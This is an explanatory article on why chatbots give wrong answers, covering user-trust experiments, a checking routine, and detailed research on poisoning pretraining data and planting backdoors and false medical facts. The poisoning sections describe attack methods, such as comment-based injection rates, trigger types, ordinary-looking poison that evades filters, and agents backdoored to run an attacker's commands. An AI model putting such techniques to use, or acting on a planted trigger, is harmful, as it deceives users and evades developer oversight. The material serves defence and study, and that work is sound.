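- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, such as a remark that few sources list the same instructions.

Participants then rated the answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Those who saw some indication of confidence gave wrong answers an average of 3.62 and right answers 3.77. The averages for the whole sample were almost the same, at 3.63 and 3.78. On average, then, participants rated even wrong answers above the middle of the scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant who saw a right answer would give a higher rating than a random participant who saw a wrong one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared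 with 50 per cent by chance.

The confidence indicators had an effect of about the same size. People rated answers labeled high confidence 3.77 on average and those labeled low confidence 3.62. The high-confidence label raised ratings of right and wrong answers about equally. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to whether the answer was right, so the labels could not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment shows that people respond to confidence indicators, but it did not test how well people would do with accurate ones.

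A rough estimate is possible, because the researchers found no sign that the effects of confidence and correctness depended on each other. Adding the two effects gives these average ratings:

| Confidence display | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High for right answers, low for wrong ones | 3.85 | 3.54 | 0.31 |
| Low for right answers, high for wrong ones | 3.70 | 3.69 | 0.01 |

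By this estimate, a display that is always accurate doubles people's small ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a display that is always misleading cancels it. Even with the accurate display, the difference is only about a third of a point.

The type of indicator mattered little, though plain labels and source icons earned slightly more trust than percentages. Participants who saw sources together with confidence expressed in words gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer. They saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources, so seeing sources and a confident or doubtful sentence was apparently enough to reassure them.

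People rated the medical answers about 0.14 points lower than the other answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Their general caution about medicine was sensible, but it didn't help them spot the dangerous dose.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust, also on a five-point scale, fell by 1.4 points on average among those who had seen a wrong answer and rose by 0.5 among those who had seen a right one. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. These results come from ratings of a single answer that nobody had to act on. People might be more careful with a question of their own, especially if they could look things up.

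### Why a confidence display depends on calibration

A confidence display is badly calibrated if, for example, only 60 of every 100 answers marked 85 per cent are right. It then encourages people to trust the answers as if 15 were wrong, when 40 are. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found would also be shown with reassuringly high scores. Developers therefore need to check that the scores match how often real answers are right before showing them to users.

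Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that gets 80 per cent of questions right could show 80 per cent confidence beside every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell which answers to check. The confidence score helps them only if it is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

Users also have to understand what a confidence percentage means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Users who think this might check less even when the percentage is accurate. The sample is too small and too young to show how common this misunderstanding is, but a short explanation beside the percentage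 would be a simple precaution.

### Doubtful wording and highlighted passages

A chatbot can also express doubt with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Warren's group review earlier work which found that such phrases change how much people rely on an answer, and that the effect depends heavily on the wording. Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which people answered medical questions with a chatbot that expressed uncertainty and could also search the web. Searching made them less likely to agree blindly and more often right, but overall they still did worse than people without AI.

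Highlighting can point to a particular name or number instead of casting doubt on a whole page. Results so far are mixed. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting parts of an answer according to how factual they were made the answer easier to validate and raised people's trust. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject correct answers more often, much as the general warning did in the example above. People may treat a highlighted passage as wrong when the model has marked it only as uncertain.

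### Source links that people don't open

Yazan's chatbot had instructions to link to its sources every time, and the researchers made sure that the links in its first answers worked. But these links accounted for only 1 per cent of the non-AI pages that participants visited. Many people checked the answers with their own searches instead.

Links can therefore make an answer more persuasive without making users more careful. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which sources made people more confident and seemed to make the chatbot's answer more credible. Participants who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on the answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Of the aids discussed so far, opening the sources seems most likely to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only a minority may do it.

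Developers could make answers easier to check by showing the relevant passage next to each claim. In a fact-checking study cited by Warren's group, people engaged more with evidence that appeared in a drop-down panel. The group's own interviewees also preferred excerpts to bare links. Summarising related research, Müller and colleagues write that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easier, but not if they merely look authoritative. Excerpts must be copied exactly from the source, because a model could make up a convincing quotation.

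### Warnings, first answers and training

A general disclaimer, such as a line at the bottom of the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes, can remind people to check answers, but it doesn't identify which ones to check because it is the same for every answer. All the participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were warned that their adviser might be wrong, and many still gave up right answers. The experiments had no group without the warning, so they can't show how much it helped.

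Another approach is to make people answer before showing them the chatbot's answer. Müller and colleagues list this kind of design, a "cognitive forcing function", among the measures that can reduce over-reliance. Someone who has already worked out an acceleration of 2 will notice when the chatbot gives 8. But this helps little with facts the user can't work out, and it isn't enough by itself, since Jones's participants had also answered first. A disagreement is most useful when the user then checks another source instead of arguing with the chatbot.

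The most encouraging evidence for training users comes from Yazan and colleagues, who found that people who knew more AI terms were better at resisting false answers. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this knowledge had about 50 per cent higher odds of finding the right answer. Their score made no clear difference when the chatbot was right.

People who know more about AI therefore seem to have better judgement, not just more suspicion. But the researchers didn't train anyone, and people who know these terms may differ in other ways, such as how good they are at searching. The study can't show whether a three-hour course like the one in Louisiana would help.

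In Jones's experiments, feedback on past answers made people less likely to rely on a bad adviser, but more likely to accept a good adviser's first wrong answer. A poor record is therefore a good reason to stop using a chatbot, but even one with a good record still needs checking.

### A checking routine in order of cost

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95 per cent said they sometimes checked what a chatbot told them, but only 14 people said they always did. The routine below is meant to direct that effort to where it matters. It draws on the cases and experiments above, none of which tested the whole routine.

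1. Find the claim that matters. This takes seconds. It is the claim that would change what the reader does if it were false, such as the dose in an answer about a drug. The history of the drug can usually wait.
2. Open the source cited for that claim. If there is no source, or it doesn't exist, the claim has no support yet, however good the rest of the answer looks.
3. Confirm that the source says so. Searching the page for the number, the name or a few words of the quotation is often enough, but a lawyer has to read the relevant part of the judgment.
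4. Look for an independent source. This takes longer, because two websites may have copied the same mistake. A drug's official label or a court's own records are better than a second article, and a second answer from the same chatbot hardly counts.
5. Stop when the remaining risk is acceptable.

The fourth step can go wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people searched the web to judge whether news was true. Searching made them 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to end up on unreliable pages. Deciding what would be a good source before searching is therefore better than accepting the first page that agrees with the chatbot.

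If the source does not support the claim, the user needs to remove the claim as well as the reference. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from 2025, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. According to Vaquill, the court called this a cover-up. Users also need to recheck any text that a chatbot rewrites after a correction, which the Louisiana lawyer failed to do.

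For the last step, a simple calculation helps. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × harm if nobody notices it > cost of the check,

assuming that the check would find the error. If 6.57 per cent of a model's citations are invented and looking one up takes two minutes, the check saves time whenever an invented citation would cost more than about half an hour to put right. In a court filing it almost always would, so a lawyer should check every citation. Someone with a cheap snake plant can stop after one good gardening page. Someone about to take labetalol should ask a doctor or pharmacist about the dose, even if the chatbot's link seems to confirm it.

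## How training data is poisoned and what protects it

A chatbot may give a wrong dose of labetalol because it guessed, or because someone poisoned its training data by publishing wrong doses, hoping developers would train on them. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs a behaviour to plant and a way to get text into the training data. The text then has to get past the developer's filters, and its effect has to survive post-training. Outsiders usually can't see which pages a company trains on, so they can't count on any particular page reaching the model.

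In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on an ordinary website would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They then replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text and ran the copies through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. The table applies their rates to 100,000 pages.

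| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 100,000 |
| Page has public comments | 3,400 |
| Comment is still there after software extracts the text | about 2,440 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | about 700 |
| Page passes the filter for English | about 280 |
| Page passes the quality filter | about 130 |

About 0.13 per cent of crawled pages could therefore carry a stranger's comment into the training data. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent. At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 comments in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, would not work because their content doesn't appear in the text that such crawlers save.

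Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming anyone. They counted every page with comments as open to an attacker, so their estimate may be too high if some of those sites block automated comments. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than the one Graf and colleagues used. The researchers expect attacks to be easier in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the total.

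### Backdoors, planted beliefs and edited models

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present. Someone who never uses the phrase sees a normal chatbot. A planted belief is easier to discover but can reach more people, because it needs no trigger. If a model learns the wrong dose for a drug from poisoned pages, it may give that dose to anyone who asks.

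Someone with a copy of a model can also edit its weights, which are its adjustable numbers, without changing the training data. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts. The researchers tested this with 1,025 such facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

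Weight editing mainly threatens people who download open models from strangers, because an attacker can't edit a model on a company's own computers without breaking in. Clean training data doesn't protect against it. A better precaution is to download the model from its original developer and check that the files match the published ones.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reported the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining data up to then. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power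 efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models.

The planted behaviour was a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the new text:

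perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token)).

If a model gives every token it writes a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Gibberish has a high perplexity because almost any token could come next. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without it. The attack didn't work reliably at any size with 100 documents. The minimum may lie between the two, since the researchers tested only three document counts. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after seeing about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, as long as more followed.

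Souly and colleagues then tried another backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

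The researchers found the same pattern when they tested a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. But developers usually choose fine-tuning data themselves, so an outsider has less chance of getting anything into it.

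### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Earlier experiments, such as those by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, larger models seemed harder to poison because they train on more text. The next table compares the assumption with the new result, using the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens to calculate the figures.

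| Model | Training text | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, 250 documents are about one six-hundredth of the number implied by the old assumption. If the pattern continues, poisoning will get easier as models grow, because developers will collect text from more places while attackers will need no more documents.

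A plausible explanation is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so adding clean documents makes the poisoned ones rarer but doesn't contradict the link between the trigger and the gibberish. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps with poisoned text, because the attack needed more examples when they packed many into each step.

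This explanation may not apply to false facts. A page with a wrong dose competes with every page that gives the right one, and a larger training set usually contains more correct pages. The gibberish experiments therefore don't show that 250 pages would be enough to change a large model's answers about labetalol.

Percentages do matter for overall damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

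Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*,

where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. The group prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the training objective responded smoothly to contamination. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. In their experiments *a* was not a whole number. They can reproduce such exponents in a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information, though its link to real language models is still a hypothesis. They didn't test backdoors, which can work at shares far too small for this kind of damage to be noticeable.

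Anthropic argues that the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The estimate by Graf and colleagues suggests that getting text in is feasible, but their comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments, so it is unclear whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents.

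The study has other limits. Commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and even LLaMA 2, from 2023, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or a way around safety rules. The pretraining experiments stopped before post-training, so they don't show whether the backdoor would have reached a finished chatbot.

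### Planted medical falsehoods

In the best-known test of planted false facts, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University simulated an attack on a popular training set. Their article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, describes the study in a notice titled *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

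The training set was The Pile, an open collection of text. According to the technology site TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics appeared more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5 per cent of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles, then made versions of The Pile in which these articles replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on these versions made more false statements about the targeted topics and gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted.

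The team then lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001 per cent of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts still increased by 4.8 per cent, while TechSpot reports that more than 7 per cent of the answers contained incorrect information. The increase is more useful, because models trained on clean text also make medical errors. But the prompts were meant to provoke bad answers, so the increase doesn't show how often an ordinary patient would get one. Its size also depends on how the researchers graded harm, which neither TechSpot nor the university's summary explains.

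Even 0.001 per cent of the training data can be a lot of text. The team calculated that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model would take 40,000 articles, which they could generate for less than $100. This estimate assumes that the required share stays the same as models grow. Nobody has yet shown whether poisoning a model with false medical facts takes a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents, as in the gibberish experiments.

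The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. A benchmark score averages over many subjects, so it can hide errors in one of them. If 10 of 1,000 exam questions concern a poisoned topic and the model gets 3 more of them wrong, its score falls by 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model adds dangerous advice to a longer answer.

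The team had more success with a check on the models' answers. Software picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reports that the check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content in a simulation. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7 per cent. These figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. A hospital using the check would still need somebody to review the flagged answers, and about 8 per cent of the harmful content would get through.

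### What a planted fact does to other answers

Asking a model directly about a planted fact may be a poor measure of the harm. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on text that gave some countries false capitals, with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching models on the true capitals. The poisoned models assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases.

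The researchers also had the models play a guessing game, in which each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The poisoned models led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matching models did. One Llama model favoured the false capital 99.4 per cent of the time in the direct test, but the program chose it in just 2.8 per cent of that model's games.

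The planted facts also caused other mistakes. With a Gemma model, the program's accuracy fell from 88.1 to 61.7 per cent, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 percentage points more often. Checking only for the false capital would have missed most of the loss, which came from the program choosing other wrong cities. This probably happened because some of the model's answers fitted the true capital and others the false one.

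A general knowledge test did not reveal the poisoning either. After training on false capitals, a Qwen model scored 4.39 points lower on 14,042 exam questions. But the matching model, trained on true capitals, dropped by nearly the same amount, with a difference of only 0.31 points, so the extra training itself caused most of the decline.

In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson. The models often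 repeated the story without the number, so a search for "183" would have missed some false answers.

In these tests the false material was far more concentrated than it would be in pretraining. The bushfire posts made up 1.76 per cent of the additional training text, more than a thousand times the lowest share in the medical study. The bushfire case also shows how similar planted falsehoods and copied errors can be. The people who wrote the posts were addressing other people, so if a developer had collected them by accident, the resulting false answers would have been copied errors.

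### Whether poisoning survives post-training

Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on this question inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they had poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those backdoors had been planted after pretraining.

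Two studies from 2026 followed poisoned text from pretraining to the finished model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. They planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command when the prompt contained a trigger, either a rare string of characters or an ordinary kind of file path containing a company's name. They then trained the models further on clean examples, human preferences and rewards for completed tasks. The table shows how many prompts with the trigger produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned.

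| Model size | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts produces high figures, because an agent that fails 2 per cent of the time would fail at least once in 32 independent attempts about 48 per cent of the time. The measure is still reasonable for a product with many users, since an attacker may need only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on general tests.

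Clean post-training did not remove this backdoor. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It began to work once they had learned that format, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss it.

When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 short documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the text, the rare string still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. These documents contained about as many tokens in total as the 250 in the gibberish study, so a more complex behaviour seems to need more text. The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, one run reached 20.0 per cent, while the average of three was 10.5.

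Graf and colleagues instead planted preferences, such as one for Citroën over Renault, and found that post-training weakened them. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence matching the planted preference than to the same sentence with the brand names swapped. The figures below are again for a poisoned share of 0.1 per cent.

| Model size | After pretraining: clean → poisoned | After post-training: clean → poisoned |
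|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% → 73.9% | 56.5% → 63.9% |
| 709 million | 52.1% → 72.9% | 53.5% → 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% → 71.5% | 51.3% → 54.0% |

The larger models lost most of the planted preference. What remained is hard to distinguish from chance, because the researchers used only 20 test items for each pair of names. In the study by Hu and colleagues, however, larger models kept more of the backdoor. The results may differ because a trigger seldom appears in post-training data, so the model doesn't learn to ignore it there, whereas ordinary conversations may affect how a model talks about brands. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two groups also used different kinds of poisoned text, post-training and measures.

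The medical study is less reassuring than the one on brands. TechSpot reports that further training on instructions and changes to the prompt did little to reduce the planted misinformation, so it would be unwise to assume that post-training removes planted claims.

All of these researchers attacked models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. Their experiments show what poisoning can do, but not that anyone has planted a falsehood in a commercial chatbot this way.

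### Keeping poisoned text out

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defenses against data poisoning into those that remove suspicious examples before training, those that limit their influence during training, and those that examine or repair the finished model.

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it and whether strangers could add text to the page. The developer could use it to give less weight to pages with open comment sections, or to compare copies from different dates and look closely at recent additions. If one planted page was discovered, the developer could also find others from the same source. Graf and colleagues recommend such measures but didn't test them. Choosing reputable sources doesn't fully protect the data either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have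 altered up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text for a training set.

Filters remove most planted comments. Of the pages whose comments survived text extraction, only 5.5 per cent passed all the filters that Graf and colleagues used. But those filters look for badly written, repetitive or non-English pages, not for lies, and pages with genuine comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent. A filter that finds 95 per cent of poisoned documents may also be too weak if a small number is enough for an attack to work. If an attacker got 5,000 documents into the collection, 250 would remain. The filter would have to find more than 98 per cent to bring the number below 100, where the gibberish attack failed.

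Poisoned text is especially difficult to filter out when it looks normal. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary-looking documents planted their backdoor far more effectively than imitation chatbot conversations, which are easier to recognise. With the file-path trigger, the largest model ran the command on 92.7 per cent of prompts when poisoned with the documents, compared with 3.2 per cent when poisoned with the conversations.

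In the test by Graf and colleagues, deduplication (the removal of repeated documents) did not change how many planted comments survived. This makes sense because the same comment on two news sites sits inside two different pages. Comparing shorter passages might catch the repeated comment, but not if the attacker reworded each copy.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf's group found that rewriting removed the strange strings of text used in gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived. This is because a good rewrite keeps what a page says, even if it is false.

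### Repairing the model or checking what it does

Further training on clean text weakens some backdoors. Souly and colleagues taught Pythia to switch to German almost every time it saw the trigger, then continued its training for at least 1,700 steps without poisoned text. The success rate fell slowly, and backdoors that started with similar success rates faded at different speeds, so a developer can't know in advance how much clean training is enough.

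Training on a correction is more direct, but it requires knowing which fact is false. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, such training restored the right answers to direct questions but did not fully repair decisions that relied on the corrected fact. A developer should therefore test a corrected model on summaries and decisions as well as on the fact.

Developers can also search a finished model for triggers, but they cannot try every possibility. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 8 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers of just three tokens. Trying similar phrases may not help either, because phrases that only resembled the trigger did not work on Pythia. Practical methods look for unusual inputs, or for signs inside the model, which requires access to its weights. An ordinary file path used as a trigger would be particularly hard to recognise as suspicious.

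Because of these problems, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue a command before it can cause harm. Software can block dangerous commands, run the agent in an isolated environment or ask a person for approval. The group proposed these safeguards but did not measure how well they would stop its own attack. The safeguards also help only when the harm comes from an action, so they would not stop a chatbot from telling a patient the wrong dose.

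Of the defences described here, the knowledge-graph check has the best evidence for text answers. It can catch a false claim without anyone knowing the cause, so it also works on fabrications and copied errors. But it needs a reliable database of the subject, and few subjects have one as complete as medicine's.

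## How to tell a made-up answer from a planted one

In July 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors falsehoods online, asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot replied that the claim came from a 2025 report in the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published such a report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread the claim with a video that impersonated the magazine, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Someone who searched for the report without knowing about the video would probably conclude that the chatbot had made up the reference, as ChatGPT did in *Mata v. Avianca*.

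Whoever has to fix a wrong answer needs to know its cause, but someone who only wants the truth about the soldiers doesn't. Training a model to say "I don't know" reduces fabrication, for example, but the video stays online and can turn up in the next search.

| | Fabrication | Copied error | Planted falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody meant the model to say it | The writer was addressing people and did not set out to mislead a model | Someone wanted a model to say it |
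| Usual cause | A missing or poorly learned fact, and training that rewards guessing | Mistaken or outdated text in the training data or a retrieved page | Text inserted into training data or web pages, or edited weights |
| Questions most affected | Obscure people, references, exact figures | Common misconceptions and facts that have changed | Whatever the attacker chose, most easily a subject with little other coverage |
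| Repeating the question | The answer often changes, though some inventions recur every time | The answer usually stays the same | The answer usually stays the same if the attack worked well |
| Dependence on a trigger | None | None | A backdoor needs one, but a planted belief or web page does not |
| Findable source | Usually none, even if the answer has a link | Usually | Often, but not if the page has gone or the attacker edited the weights |
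| Who can repair it | The developer, or a user who supplies a reliable document | The page's author, or the developer | The developer, or a site or search company that removes the page |

Nobody can see intent in an answer, so a user has to rely on the other rows, and most of those describe only what is usually or often true. Copied errors and planted falsehoods are especially hard to tell apart because in both cases the model repeats text that really exists.

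### Why a repeated answer proves little

Many tests for hallucination, including semantic entropy, work by asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement among its answers as a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that a model making up a date gives its most likely answer a probability of 80 per cent. The chance that ten independent answers all contain that date is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If the model has instead firmly learned a false date and gives it a probability of 99 per cent, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The test would therefore catch most made-up dates and miss most firmly learned false ones, whether the model learned them from a historian's mistake or from an attacker.

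Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly this affects detection. For each question, they compared the model's most likely answer with 15 others sampled at random. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted the error as self-consistent. They then tested how well several detectors could separate wrong answers from right ones in four models, using trivia and science questions.

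Tan and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied across repeated answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that did not. It can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, which gives them a higher error score than an error that never changes. Tan and colleagues didn't test planted falsehoods.

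Larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the question was repeated, but the number of errors that stayed the same held steady or rose slightly. These repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the total as models grow, which makes asking again a less useful check.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions. Of 1,000 false answers, 700 are fabricated, 295 are copied and 5 are planted. When somebody repeats the questions, 10 per cent of the fabricated answers come back unchanged every time, as do 90 per cent of each of the other two kinds.

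| Origin | False answers | Consistent | Share of consistent answers | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 700 | 70 | 21% | 630 |
| Copied | 295 | 265.5 | 78% | 29.5 |
| Planted | 5 | 4.5 | 1.3% | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 100% | 660 |

Planted answers make up 0.5 per cent of all the false answers and 1.3 per cent, or about 1 in 76, of the consistent ones. The share rises only because the test for consistency removes most of the fabrications, and nearly all of what remains is ordinary copying. An answer that keeps changing is much more informative, since 630 of the 660 changing answers, or 95 per cent, are fabrications.

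For some subjects, fabrications may recur more often than the assumed 10 per cent. *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), an article by the security company Xygeni, cites a study in which researchers ran identical programming requests ten times each. Of the software package names the models made up, 43 per cent appeared in all ten runs. If 43 per cent of fabrications recurred, there would be 301 consistent fabrications, and the planted share of consistent answers would fall to 0.8 per cent.

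The share of false answers that are planted to begin with matters more than the repetition. Suppose that, on a subject propagandists are known to target, 600 of the 1,000 false answers are fabricated, 300 copied and 100 planted. With the original repetition rates, 21 per cent of the consistent answers would be planted. Knowing that somebody has a motive and has been publishing on the subject is therefore better evidence of an attack than getting the same answer ten times.

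### Diagnostic steps

These steps assume the user has already established that the answer is false. A user can take the first five, although not every chatbot lets people turn search off. Only the developer can take the last.

1. Repeat the question in several new conversations, within a few minutes and with web search off. Answers that differ suggest fabrication. Differences between days are harder to interpret, because a search may find other pages. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that several of them correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others.
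2. Reword the question so that it doesn't assume the claim, for example by asking whether something happened instead of why. If the falsehood disappears, it may have come from the question. Unusual phrases deserve a separate test, because one of them could be a trigger. The user can remove the phrase and then add it to an unrelated question. If strange behaviour follows the phrase around, a backdoor becomes plausible.
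3. Compare the answers with web search off and on, as set out in the next table.
4. Search for the claim's origin, using its most distinctive name, number or phrase, and look for the earliest page. A page published after the chatbot's answer may have copied it from a chatbot.
5. Try models from other companies, also with search off. If several give the same peculiar detail, they probably learned it from the same text.
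6. A developer can read the log of pages that the chatbot retrieved, then search the training data for the claim and check when and where each copy appeared. If there are suspicious documents, the developer can train a small model with and without them to see whether the answer changes. Training data can't reveal an attack in which someone edited the weights directly.

| Search off | Search on | Likely explanation |
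|---|---|---|
| False | True | The model made the answer up or learned it in training, and the search corrected it |
| True | False | A retrieved page was wrong or planted, or the model misread it |
| False | The same falsehood | The model learned the falsehood, and the search found it too or failed to correct it |
| False | A different falsehood | The model probably guessed the first time, and the second answer needs its own check |

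A chatbot with web search turned off will often give a false answer even without an attack. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models scored only roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 when they judged claims from built-in knowledge alone. Web search helped, but unevenly.

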